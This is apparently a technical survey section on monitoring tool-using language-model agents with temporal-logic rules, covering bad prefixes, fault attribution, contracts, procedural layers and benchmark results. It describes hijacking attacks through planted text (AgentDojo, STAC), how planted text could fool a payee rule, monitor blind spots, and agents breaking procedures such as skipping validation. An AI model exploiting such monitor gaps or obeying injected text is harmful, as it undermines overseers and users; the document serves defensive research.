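To identify a bad prefix, a monitor has to distinguish a rule that can no longer be met from one that the agent has not met yet. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts. A rule is permanently satisfied or permanently violated if no continuation of the trace can change whether it holds. Otherwise it is currently satisfied or currently violated, depending on whether it would hold if the run stopped at that point.

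For the run without an eligibility check, the verdicts develop as follows:

| After step | Refund rule | Settlement rule | Reply rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 3 (refund) | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| 4 (reply) | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |

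The trace up to step 3, P(3), is a bad prefix for the refund rule because no later call can put a check before a refund that has already happened.

If no continuation of P(t) can satisfy a rule, no continuation of P(t+1) can either, because every continuation of P(t+1) is also a continuation of P(t). So once a trace has a bad prefix for a rule, every longer prefix of that trace is also bad, and the shortest bad prefix ends at the first step that violates the rule.

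The relevant continuations include ones that the desk would never allow. In the earlier example, the agent refunded EUR 120 on order A instead of EUR 180, and the desk rejects a second refund on the same order. A rule that an EUR 180 refund must eventually occur would still be "currently violated" until the run ended, because the logic allows for a later refund. The first violating step for such a rule can therefore come after the point of no return.

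Checking rules separately can also delay a report. Suppose the agent checks eligibility at step 3, replies at step 4 and issues the refund at step 5. After the reply, the reply rule allows no further steps but the settlement rule still requires one, so the agent can satisfy either rule but not both. A monitor for the two rules combined would report the reply at step 4, whereas separate monitors would report the refund at step 5, when the reply is no longer the last step. Xiao and colleagues still check their rules separately so that each report identifies the rule that failed.

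### Rules that can fail only at the end

The refund rule is a safety rule, so every trace that breaks it has a bad prefix, and the checker can tie each violation to a step during the run. The settlement rule is a completion rule, which requires something to happen eventually and so can fail only when the run ends. The reply rule combines the two types, since an early reply breaks it during the run but a missing reply breaks it only at the end.

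Many completion rules have a trigger. For example, a company might require a confirmation message after every refund:

G (refund → F confirm).

If the agent issues a refund at step 6 of a 40-step run and never confirms it, the rule fails at the end of the run, but the checker still has to report a step number. Mohammadi's checker assigns missing final actions to the last executed step, which would be step 39 here. VIGIL returns the step that created the obligation, step 6, which is more useful to someone reading the report because it identifies the unconfirmed refund. The settlement rule has no trigger, so the end of the run is the only natural place to locate its violation.

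A deadline makes a completion rule behave more like a safety rule. One of VIGIL's rule forms requires the response within a fixed number of steps. If the confirmation must follow within three steps, the rule is permanently broken at step 9, and the monitor can report it there. The monitor must still check for unmet obligations at the end of the run, in case it stops before the deadline. Deadlines can also cause new false alarms, since an agent that confirms the refund one step late breaks the rule even if the delay doesn't matter.

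### What the monitor has to store

A monitor keeps track of its current state, so it doesn't need to reread the trace at every step. For the refund rule, it has three possible states. It starts in "no check yet". A passing check moves it to "satisfied", a refund without one moves it to "violated", and any other call leaves the state unchanged. Once it reaches "satisfied" or "violated", it stays there. This is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and one next state for each state and input. Software can translate any formula of finite-trace temporal logic into such an automaton.

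The automaton for a complicated formula can be very large, so Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, avoids building it in full by storing the part of the formula that the rest of the run still has to satisfy and rewriting it after each step. For the refund rule, a customer lookup leaves the formula unchanged, a passing check reduces it to "true", and an unchecked refund reduces it to "false". The work per step depends on the rules, not on the run's length so far. On recorded runs from AgentDojo, a security benchmark for agents, the check took 0.16 milliseconds per call.

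Rewriting can place a violation too late, because ContrAgent reports one only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false". After the early reply in the previous example, the combined rules still require a refund or an escalation but also forbid any further step. This is a contradiction, but simple rewriting rules may not reduce it to "false". To catch every contradiction, a monitor would have to decide whether any trace can satisfy a formula. Fionda and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case.

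VIGIL, by Li and colleagues, stores the whole trace instead. It turns the trace into a list of facts and each rule into one condition per step, then uses a solver, a program that finds contradictions between logical statements, to check whether the facts and conditions can all be true. This takes an average of 0.27 seconds per trace. That is slow compared with ContrAgent, though the two teams measured different workloads on different machines. Most tasks still take an agent much longer than this.

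### Rules about particular objects

The refund rule as written has a gap, because a passing check on order B would permit a refund on order A. The rule needs a variable that connects the check to the refund:

for every order o: G (refund(o) → O check(o)).

Li and colleagues give a real example of why this matters. An agent processing video from a car's camera estimated the camera's own motion, then used the estimate to mark moving objects in image masks. The instructions required it to validate intermediate results, such as the motion estimate, before using them, but it ran a validation program only on the finished masks. A rule without a variable could wrongly accept this as validation of the estimate if it checked only for an earlier validation of some kind.

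VIGIL's rule requires that an item be validated before a step uses it. When the solver finds a contradiction, it returns a minimal core, a set of conditions that contradicts the facts but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. Each condition belongs to one step, so the core gives the location of the fault. In this run, the core contains only the condition for the step that used the motion estimate.

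General-purpose monitors for such rules existed before language-model agents did. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, apply one of them, MonPoly, to recorded runs. MonPoly accepts formulas with variables and time limits. One natural rule for agents is that every irreversible action on an object needs prior approval for that object:

for every object o: G (irreversible(o) → O approved(o)).

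To check this rule, a monitor can keep a table of approved objects. It adds an object when an approval arrives and looks up each object the agent acts on. The table grows with the number of approved objects, not the number of steps. DejaVu, an independently developed monitor, handles the same kind of rule but stores its sets as binary decision diagrams, a compressed representation of large sets.

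Time limits can also shrink the table, because the monitor can discard an approval once it has expired. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a short log to demonstrate a rule that allows a data export only if someone consented within the past 24 hours. The log records consent at hours 0 and 50, and exports at hours 12, 48 and 60. MonPoly reports only the export at hour 48. All three exports are the same action, so a tool that checked each call on its own could not distinguish them.

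### Where a violation shows and what caused it

When the agent issues a refund without first checking eligibility, the monitor reports the refund step. This is correct because the refund permanently breaks the rule, but the agent's mistake was omitting the check before that step.

Hardware engineers have a similar problem when they use a model checker, a program that searches a design for behaviour that breaks its specification. When the checker finds a violation, it returns a trace of signal values, and an engineer has to work out which of those values broke the rule. *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, 2009) presents a method for marking them, implemented on top of IBM's model checker RuleBase. The method takes the shortest prefix of the trace on which the rule fails and treats each signal value at each step as a possible cause. A value is a cause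 if changing it would stop the rule from failing, either immediately or after suitable changes to other values.

Beer and colleagues' definition allows for other changes, which lets it cover failures with several causes. Suppose a rule requires signals a, b and c to be true at every step, and all three are false at step 0. Correcting only one signal would still leave the rule broken, so a simple test of "would the rule have held without this?" would find no cause. Under the definition, all three are causes. The definition also considers only the shortest failing prefix, which excludes later repetitions. If a signal should always be true but is false at steps 2 and 3, only its value at step 2 is a cause.

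For the unchecked refund, the shortest failing prefix ends at step 3. Under their definition, the failure has four causes: the refund at step 3, and the absence of a passing check at each of steps 0, 1 and 2. Changing any one of these would make the refund rule hold. The marks therefore include the missing check, which the monitor's report of step 3 does not show, but they place it at every step where a check could have satisfied the rule. Another of the desk's rules requires the agent to look up an order before checking its eligibility. This narrows down the steps, because a check at step 0 would have broken that rule.

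Finding the exact set of causes is NP-complete, so it may be slow for long traces. Beer and colleagues give an approximate algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula. In their experience, it produces the exact set for most practical examples.

Fionda and colleagues distinguish sufficient reasons from minimal interventions, which a list of causes does not separate. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the violation, whatever else is true of the trace. A minimal intervention is a minimal set of facts whose change would remove the violation. For the unchecked refund, the only sufficient reason is all four facts together, because the violation requires a refund with no check at any earlier step. Each of the four facts is a minimal intervention on its own. An auditor needs the sufficient reason to prove the violation,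 while a developer can choose among the interventions to prevent it.

Both methods explain why a formula is false on a recorded trace. They do not rerun the agent, so they cannot show what it would have done after a correction, and therefore cannot identify the decisive step. For example, adding an eligibility check to the trace makes the refund rule hold, but on an order with a restocking fee, the agent might still have ignored the result and refunded the full price.

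The first violation may also be the least important one in the run. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, against 37 policy rules. All three of the benchmark's policies forbid the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 did so in 97% to 99% of the runs that passed, so a checker that reported only the first violation could easily stop there and miss something more serious. The share of tasks that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without a violation was zero with that rule included and between 19% and 59%, depending on the domain, with it excluded. Mohammadi's fixed priority would not solve this problem because it applies only to violations at the same step, but a checker that lists every violation lets the reader decide which ones matter.

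### When the environment is at fault

An agent can break a rule because a tool gave it bad information. Suppose the eligibility service has a bug and authorises a EUR 150 refund for order B, which cost EUR 120. The agent tries to refund EUR 150, the desk rejects the payment because it exceeds the order total, and the agent refunds EUR 120 instead. An ordinary checker would find that the EUR 120 refund differs from the authorised EUR 150 and report the agent's step.

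ContrAgent can separate these cases with contracts, an idea from the design of engineered systems. A contract consists of an assumption, which states what the environment must provide, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must do as long as the assumption holds. In the example, the assumption could be that the authorised amount never exceeds the order total, and the guarantee could be that the agent refunds exactly the authorised amount. ContrAgent attributes calls, their arguments and their number to the agent, and tool results, user messages and permissions to the environment.

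The system runs one monitor for each part of the contract. If the assumption is permanently violated, the environment is at fault. If the guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not, the agent is at fault. In any other case, the contract is still open. For the faulty eligibility service, the assumption fails at the check, so the report places the fault there and not at the refund.

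Under this definition, a later environment fault can clear the agent of an earlier fault, which is hard to justify. If the agent refunds the wrong amount on one order, the contract at first registers an agent fault. If the eligibility service then returns an impossible amount for a different order in the same run, the assumption fails for the whole run, and the final verdict blames only the environment. Narrower contracts, such as a separate one for each order, would reduce the problem. Contracts also identify only the environment faults that their writer anticipated, so if no assumption covers the eligibility service, the agent gets the blame for that service's errors.

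### Measurements on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues tested general rules on runs that other researchers had recorded, taken from AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains runs in which someone tries to hijack the agent through text in the data it reads, along with ordinary runs of the same tasks. STAC contains 483 chains in which each tool call looks harmless on its own but the last step is harmful. The researchers wrote five rules, each requiring an approval earlier in the run for one class of action: irreversible actions, removing protections, payments, sending data to others, and changing devices or settings. They sorted tools into these classes by keywords in the tools' names.

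| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC chains, at the harmful final step | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, a 2024 model | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

MonPoly, DejaVu, a formally verified version of MonPoly and the researchers' own program each flagged 347 STAC chains. This agreement is good evidence that the monitors evaluate the formulas correctly, but they all depend on the same translation from tool names into classes. An early version of that translation used "ack" to identify acknowledgements, so it also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After the researchers fixed this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and alarms on ordinary runs fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

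The rules fired in 29.3% of ordinary runs, which is too often for a checker that blocks actions automatically, and the researchers recommend them only for choosing runs for a person to review. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, where legitimate work involves moving money, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks but also in 79.2% of ordinary runs.

The main problem is the records. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains an approval, because the user writes only one message, at the start, and cannot approve anything later. The condition "unless someone approved it" therefore never applied, and the rules flagged every action of a risky type, giving the same verdicts as a plain list of keywords would have. In STAC, a user gave permission before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 chains. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything,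 but those runs contain no attacks, so they cannot be used to measure detection.

Rules about particular objects did better when the records contained the information they needed. For banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the payment rule with one that fires only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. Alarms on ordinary runs fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The ratio of the detection rate to the alarm rate on ordinary runs, a measure of how well the rule separates faulty runs from ordinary ones, rose from 1.80 to 2.92. These alarm rates come from only 25 ordinary GPT-4o runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the narrower rule removed 75 alarms in 700 ordinary banking runs. A similar rule for email recipients produced a smaller improvement.

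These narrower rules are only as reliable as the history they are checked against. Text planted in a message could make an unknown payee look familiar. The researchers therefore changed the rule to count a payee as known only if one of the agent's own lookups had returned the name. This stopped the manipulation they had tested and left both detection and alarms on ordinary runs unchanged. The new rule is stricter than the refund desk's pool of grounded values, which accepts any value in a successful result.

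The study shows less about location than about detection, because a run counts as detected wherever a rule fires. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. But the same rules fire on many legitimate payments and messages, so some of the early alarms may concern a harmless step in the user's own task.

Rules written for a specific procedure can be far more precise. Xiao and colleagues compiled rules from the written procedures of seven customer-service domains in another benchmark, SOPBench, and applied them to recorded runs by 23 models. For 19 of the models, the rules wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the safe runs. The rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. To find out why the rules missed the rest, the researchers corrected the program's most influential reading of the trace, which was whether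 the requested action had succeeded. With the correct answer in every run, detection rose only to 75.4%. The researchers attribute the remaining misses to requirements that the rules did not cover.

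## How is a violation assigned to a layer of the procedure?

A checker can report what kind of requirement an agent broke if every rule has a label. For example, a refund agent that escalates when it should pay breaks a rule labelled "branching", and one that pays the wrong amount breaks a rule about arguments. Over many runs, the labels show whether an agent tends to choose the wrong actions, take them in the wrong order or fill in the wrong values. This works well only if each kind of mistake breaks rules only in its own layer, but one mistake often breaks rules in several layers.

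### Six layers and a score

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) sort an agent's rules into six procedural layers. Their rule language combines temporal logic for finite traces with ready-made predicates about tool calls. The table gives one possible rule per layer for order A at the refund desk, where a 10% restocking fee reduces the authorised refund to EUR 180.

| Layer | Rule for order A | Holds if the agent | Weight |
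|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | BranchCalled(`issue_refund`, `escalate`) | issued a refund and never escalated | 2.0 |
| Prompt-derived arguments | CalledWith(`get_customer`, email) | looked up the customer by the email address in the request | 1.5 |
| Global order | InOrder(the six calls of a correct run) | made the six calls in that order, with or without others in between | 4.0 |
| Pairwise order | Before(`check_eligibility`, `issue_refund`) | made its first eligibility check before its first refund | 3.0 |
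| Call counts | CalledN(`check_eligibility`, 1, =) | checked eligibility exactly once | 3.0 |
| Exact arguments | arguments of `issue_refund` = (order A, EUR 180) | refunded exactly EUR 180 on order A | 1.0 |

The two argument layers differ in where their values come from. The request contains the email address, but the agent has to get EUR 180 from an earlier result. One early mistake can therefore make many later arguments wrong. Elkoussy and Perez gave exact arguments the lowest weight so that a single arithmetic error would not bring the score close to zero.

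The compliance score is the share of the total weight that belongs to satisfied rules:

C = 1 − (weight of violated rules ÷ weight of all rules).

With one rule per layer, the total weight is 14.5. Five faults on order A would then score as follows:

| Fault | Layers that fail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds EUR 200 instead of EUR 180 | exact arguments | 0.931 |
| Checks eligibility twice | call counts | 0.793 |
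| Refunds EUR 180, then checks eligibility | global order, pairwise order | 0.517 |
| Refunds EUR 180 and never checks eligibility | global order, pairwise order, call counts | 0.310 |
| Escalates instead of refunding | branching, global order, pairwise order, exact arguments | 0.310 |

The overpayment costs the company EUR 20 and scores 0.931, while the late check costs it nothing and scores 0.517. The weights reflect how far a run departs from the procedure's structure, so a company that worries mainly about money would need different weights. The last two faults, a skipped check and a wrong branch, get the same score, so only the list of failed layers distinguishes them.

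### Where seven models fail

Elkoussy and Perez generated their benchmark from 12 templates, which include loops, branches and combinations of the two. In one template, the agent obtains a list of numbers, passes each even number to one tool and each odd number to another, then uses another tool to add up the results. The eight tools do fixed arithmetic and have names like `tool_a`, so an agent can't guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program carries out the procedure correctly and records its calls, and the rules come from that reference run.

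Each template has five difficulty levels, which vary one quantity, such as the length of the list. Correct runs take between 2 and 50 calls. Seven models attempted every template six times at every level, for 360 runs per model in each of three settings. The results below are for the baseline setting, in which the checker only scored the finished trace. In the other two settings, it intervened during the run. The layer columns give the percentage of rule checks that passed.

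| Model | Branching | Prompt-derived arguments | Global order | Pairwise order | Call counts | Exact arguments | Compliance | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 62.2% | 76.2% | 98.3% | 99.6% | 0.909 | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 86.2% | 99.2% | 68.6% | 80.5% | 88.9% | 94.4% | 0.874 | 43.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98.6% | 98.8% | 45.0% | 60.3% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 0.831 | 82.8% |
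| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 99.0% | 29.2% | 48.9% | 94.3% | 94.8% | 0.789 | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.6% | 98.1% | 15.3% | 31.2% | 95.0% | 96.1% | 0.735 | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.9% | 93.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 87.2% | 83.0% | 0.617 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.2% | 74.1% | 11.9% | 24.9% | 86.4% | 68.1% | 0.596 | 55.6% |

Global order is the weakest layer for every model and pairwise order is the second weakest, but a model can do badly on both and still answer correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only 15.3% of its global-order checks, yet 94.4% of its answers were right. All seven figures in the global-order column correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 360, so each run probably had one global-order rule. If so, DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied the rule in 55 runs and answered correctly in 340, so at least 285 runs broke the required order and still produced the right answer. If these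 violations count as faults, they are silent faults as defined earlier.

By contrast, Qwen3-Next-80B has the second-highest compliance score but only 43.3% correct answers. By the same arithmetic, at least 91 of its runs satisfied the global-order rule and ended in a wrong answer. One likely reason is that no layer checks the work an agent does between calls. In a template called `exists_selection`, the agent has to keep a running total itself, and an addition error doesn't break any rule about tool calls. Gemma-4-26B reached 96.5% compliance on that template with 6.7% correct answers. Averaging also contributes, because a run can satisfy nearly all of its rules and still go wrong at the one call that determines the answer.

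Compliance and correctness tend to rise together, but the correlation across the 84 combinations of model and template was only 0.60. Scoring compliance is therefore a poor substitute for checking the answer, and checking the answer is a poor substitute for scoring compliance.

The weights in the first table also understate how much pairwise order affects the overall score, because a layer's influence also depends on how many rules are written for it. Pairwise order accounted for between 55% and 77% of the weight each model lost, even though a pairwise rule weighs less than a global one and passes more often. A typical task must therefore contain several pairwise rules. In an example task from Elkoussy and Perez, the weights add up to 46.5, more than three times the total for one rule per layer.

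### One mistake, several layers

The agent that refunds EUR 180 without checking eligibility makes one mistake and fails three layers. The count rule fails because there is no check, and the global-order rule fails because one of its six calls is missing. The pairwise rule fails because of how AgentLTL defines "before". With first(x) for the position of the first call to tool x,

Before(x, y) = first(x) < first(y), and false if x or y never occurs.

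A missing call therefore looks like a call in the wrong place.

The layer label on a failed rule can be misleading, as an example of the checker's output shows. In that run, the agent passed each number in the list (8, 2 and 46) to `tool_b`, which returned 11 every time, and `tool_d` added the results to get 33. The run satisfied all six of its rules, whose weights total 17. If the agent had skipped `tool_d` and added the results itself, the answer would still be 33, but three rules would fail. One requires a call to `tool_d` and is labeled "branching". The other two, one in each order layer, require other tools to come before `tool_d`. The score would fall to 8 ÷ 17, or 0.471. Both call-count rules would pass, because they count only the calls in the middle of the procedure. An engineer who trusted the labels would look for problems with branching and order, when the agent had left out a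 call.

The labels in that output also do not match the layer definitions. The rule that `tool_b` must come before `tool_d` concerns a single pair of calls, but it is labeled global-order and has the higher weight of 4.0.

DECLARE, an established language for rules about business processes, treats missing calls differently. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) gives the definition of its precedence rule, which for the refund desk would be

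Precedence(check, refund) = ¬refund W check.

The refund rule is shorter when written with the operator W ("weak until"). The rule holds if the agent escalates and never refunds, so taking the wrong branch no longer counts as a pairwise-order fault.

The drawback is that a rule can hold because nothing happened. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes such a rule as satisfied "in a trivial way". An agent that makes no calls satisfies every precedence rule, so the specification needs separate rules for the calls that must occur. Under AgentLTL's "before", an idle agent earns no credit for order, which is more useful for scoring than for diagnosis.

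The precedence rule fails both when a check is skipped and when it is late, but adding a weaker DECLARE rule can separate the two cases. RespondedExistence(refund, check) requires any run with a refund to contain a check, before or after the refund. As *Detection of statistically significant differences between process variants through declarative rules* (2021) explains, any run that satisfies the precedence rule also satisfies this one. A checker could therefore test the weaker rule first. If the weaker rule fails, the check is missing, and the checker can omit the resulting order violation. If the weaker rule holds but the precedence rule fails, the check came too late.

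Missing calls cannot account for most of the order failures in the benchmark. Qwen3.5-397B passed 98.3% of its call-count checks but failed the global-order check in 37.8% of runs. This comparison is rough, because each run has several count checks and a run with one missing call can still pass most of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results support the same conclusion. It rarely failed a check on counts or exact arguments and nearly always reached the right answer, so it seems to have made the right calls with the right values, but in an order that the checker rejected.

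Some of those rejections may be for harmless differences. Suppose the list contains 4, 7 and 10. The reference run processes the numbers in that order (even, odd, even) and then adds up the results. An agent that processes both even numbers before the odd one makes the same calls with the same values, but it fails the global-order rule because the tool names are not in the required order.

### Out of order, or at the same time?

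Another explanation, from Elkoussy and Perez, is that agents batch calls, which means requesting several in one turn (a single model output) even though the procedure lists them one after another. The software library that ran the agents supports batching, and Hugging Face's *Agents*, part of the library's documentation, lists a setting for how many tool calls may run in parallel.

Whether a batch breaks an order rule depends on how the checker numbers the calls. The formal definitions in AgentLTL's appendix put all calls in a single sequence and compare their positions, ignoring the turn number stored in the raw record. A batch would therefore pass if its calls were recorded in the right order. But Elkoussy and Perez refer to "step-boundary ordering" when discussing their results, which suggests that one call precedes another only if it belongs to an earlier turn. On that reading, any batch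 fails if a rule requires an order among its calls. They do not report how many order failures involved a batch, so batching could explain most of them or only a few.

The choice between comparing positions and comparing turns also matters at the refund desk. Suppose the agent requests the eligibility check and then the refund in the same turn. A checker that compares positions passes the run because the check comes before the refund. But the agent committed to the refund before seeing the result of the check, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Comparing turns catches this fault. However, if the agent looks up the order and then reads the refund policy and checks eligibility together in one later turn, a checker that compares turns would report a violation of the global order, even though neither call needs the other's result.

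Neither method of numbering is right for every pair of calls, so a rule writer has to decide which pairs really depend on each other. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to act in parallel, sorts pairs of tools into four groups:

- the later tool needs a value that only the earlier one can supply;
- the later tool needs something that the earlier one created or changed;
- the tools usually appear in this order, but the request alone is enough to call the later one;
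- the tools are independent.

A language model does the sorting in ParaAgent, but a person could apply the same categories when writing rules. A person applying them would still miss some requirements. On order A, the refund amount comes from the eligibility check. On an order with no restocking fee, the agent can take the amount from the order lookup, so only the written procedure requires the check. Analyzing which data each tool needs would not reveal that requirement.

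Comparing turns also affects models unequally. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tool use, Grok-4.5 averaged 2.06 calls per turn and Seed-2.1-Pro averaged 1.80, while some other models averaged at least four. The benchmark counts parallel calls as a strength because they shorten the run and lower its cost. A model that batches independent calls could therefore score worse on order than a slower model that does the same work.

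*CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the ambiguity by using separate rules for order and parallelism. One of its 12 constraint types sets which calls must come earlier, another sets which calls must occur together (such as logging a change while making it), and a third limits how many calls the agent may make at once. The other types cover the total number of calls and turns, the tools and their parameters, and the form of the final reply. A program checks the constraints after every model output, so the type and turn of each violation are known.

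In their tests on 200 tasks, none of nine models completed more than 20% while satisfying every constraint. Violations were especially common for constraints on resources, such as the number of calls, and on the final reply. AgentLTL's layers don't cover the form of a reply or a limit on turns. A finding that "order is the weakest layer" therefore depends on the tasks and on which layers someone chose to include.

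### From a layer to a step

Checking a rule over the whole trace produces a verdict and assigns any violation to a layer, but it doesn't always identify the step where the violation occurred. For example, a failed count rule shows that the agent checked eligibility twice or never, but not where in the run the error occurred.

Checking growing prefixes can recover the step. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes how to do this for DECLARE, with one monitor for each rule that tracks the rule through the four verdicts introduced earlier. When a rule becomes permanently violated, the current step gives the location and the rule's label gives the layer. For the six rules on order A, the results are mixed:

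| Rule | Mistake | When the violation is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise order | refund without an earlier check | at the refund |
| Branching | escalation | at the escalation |
| Call counts | second check | at the second check |
| Call counts | no check | at the end of the run |
| Prompt-derived arguments | lookup with the wrong email address | at the end of the run |
| Global order | any calls in the wrong order | at the end of the run |

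The rule on prompt-derived arguments can fail only at the end because it requires just one lookup with the right address, and the agent might still make one. The global-order rule can also fail only at the end, because it accepts extra calls and an agent that got the sequence wrong could in principle start again and make all six calls correctly. Prefix checking therefore cannot attribute a violation to a step in the layer with the largest weight and the lowest pass rates, at least as Elkoussy and Perez define it.

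The software seems to apply stricter rules for global order and prompt-derived arguments than the published definitions describe. Under those definitions, neither kind of rule could fail before the run ended. Yet when the software checked calls during the run, it intervened about 62,800 times over global order and 61,100 times over prompt-derived arguments, far more often than for any other layer.

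Stricter versions are easy to write. The formula G (lookup → right email), where *lookup* stands for a customer lookup and *right email* for the address in the request, fails at the first lookup with a wrong address. A set of precedence rules between neighbouring calls can replace the global-order rule, and each one fails at the call that comes too early. However, an agent can then no longer correct a mistaken lookup without leaving a violation on record, which may or may not be what the company wants.

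A fault report should take the step from the earliest violation and the layer from the whole pattern of failed rules. If the agent refunds without checking eligibility, the pairwise rule fails at the refund, while the count and global-order rules fail only when the run ends. Using the first violation alone would give a useful step but mislabel the missing call as an order fault.

### Layers as stages of the work

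AgentLTL's layers group rules by what they require. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) divides the agent's work into stages and pairs each stage with its own check. The idea comes from the V-model in software engineering, which matches each stage of design with a stage of testing: unit tests for the detailed design, integration tests for the architecture and acceptance tests for the requirements.

| Stage | What it specifies | Paired check | What the check examines |
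|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | what an acceptable answer looks like | acceptance | the final answer |
| Decomposition | the subtasks, their order and the data passed between them | integration | the intermediate results taken together |
| Step | one tool, one argument and the type of result expected | unit | the result of one step |

When a check rejects work, the controller, an ordinary program, sends it back to the stage paired with that check. The agent repeats one step if a unit check fails and returns to the plan if an integration check fails. Each stage has a limited number of retries, after which the agent stops and reports which stage failed. Every check starts with a "gate", a fixed program that tests for problems such as an empty result or an answer of the wrong type. A judge model may then review the work, but only if it passed the gate.

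Afoud and Wu illustrate the scheme with an agent fixing a bug that strips the time zone from timestamps. The agent plans to change two files, and each edit passes its own tests, but the rest of the test suite fails because other code still expects the old format. Since the edits are correct individually but wrong in combination, the fault lies in the plan, and repeating either edit would not help. AgentLTL's layers would not separate faults in the plan from faults in carrying it out. A wrong argument is classed as an argument fault whether the agent misread a correct plan or followed a bad one.

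The pilot study tests only part of this design. It uses five questions from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several linked lookups, and a small model with 8 billion parameters. Afoud and Wu built the unit and acceptance checks but not the integration check, because they considered that answering questions produces nothing to assemble. They compared five versions of the agent in 47 runs:

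| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Gates and a planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Gates, a planner and judge models | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The plain agents never finished by themselves. They hit a 12-step limit or, when the researchers removed it, repeated the same tool call until the model's provider cut them off. With gates and no planner, the agent answered eight times out of ten and otherwise stopped with a stated reason. No version gave a wrong answer. The gates rejected 24 results, and eight of those rejections led to a different result that passed the checks. Judge models that assessed answers rejected them three times, and one of those rejections led to such a correction.

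These figures do not establish how much the checks contributed. The versions with gates also had three safeguards that involve no evaluation, including one that blocks identical repeat calls. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this safeguard alone might have prevented the endless repetition. The sample is also smaller than the number of runs suggests. They report that the second pass with gates and no planner reproduced the first exactly, so the eight successes are four questions answered twice. They report the same for the version with a planner, but two identical passes cannot produce its one success in ten runs.

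The pilot does not measure whether the stage that a rejection points to is the stage at fault, which is the claim that matters for locating faults. One of its failures suggests what happens when a stage has no check. The question asks for the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent's plan had four subtasks:

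1. Find where Esparza was born. The agent correctly found Guadalajara in Mexico.
2. Find the navigator father of the person whose name is associated with that region. The agent found Giovanni Battista Caviglia, which is wrong.
3. Find who explored the east coast of "the region" found in subtask 2. The agent found James Cook.
4. Find the navigator with the name found in subtask 3. The agent searched until it ran out of steps.

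Every result passed the unit check because it had the right type and appeared in a retrieved text. The acceptance check had no answer to examine. The fault was in the plan, where subtask 3 expected a region but subtask 2 supplied a person. A simple integration gate that compared the two types would have rejected the chain at subtask 3 and sent the agent back to planning. Without that gate, the problem became visible only in subtask 4, two subtasks after the first wrong result.

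The planner's poor record fits this account. One of the 12 runs that carried out a plan succeeded, compared with 12 of the 15 that treated the question as a single task. But planning also divided a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks, leaving three steps for each, just enough to search, read and answer. The pilot can't separate the effect of having too few steps from the effect of not checking the plan.

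### Telling faults apart

Layers are most useful for diagnosis when each corresponds to a separate cause. AgentLTL's two order layers don't separate causes well. The seven models rank in the same order on both, which Elkoussy and Perez attribute to the same failures breaking both kinds of rule, so an engineer learns little more from the two layers than from one. Separating missing, late and batched calls would be more informative, because a missing call may need a clearer instruction, while a harmless batch needs a change to the rule.

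Some shared failures are unavoidable because a missing call also disturbs the order. They matter less if each fault produces a different pattern of failed layers. On order A, skipping the check and taking the wrong branch both fail the two order layers, but only the skipped check fails the count layer and only the wrong branch fails the branching layer. To test a set of layers for this, one can insert one known fault at a time and record which layers fail, as Zhang, Wang and Lei did for software layers. Elkoussy and Perez scored runs whose true faults had not been established, so their results do not show how often the failing layer is the right one to repair.

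Coverage is harder to test because a set of layers does not show what it leaves out. Elkoussy and Perez list timing, resource use, privacy and coordination between agents as outside their six layers, and the wrong totals in `exists_selection` are outside them too. Nearly every rule was satisfied despite those totals, so a person comparing the score with the answer would at least notice that something was missing. The question about Esparza is more troublesome because the missing check on the plan let a planning fault appear as a failed search.

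## How is a run compared with a model of the procedure or a reference run?

Separate rules cover only the requirements that someone thought to write down. Another approach is to compare the trace with a description of whole correct runs. This description can be a model that generates every permitted sequence of steps, or a single reference run. Researchers in process mining, who analyse companies' records of orders, invoices and other cases, call this conformance checking.

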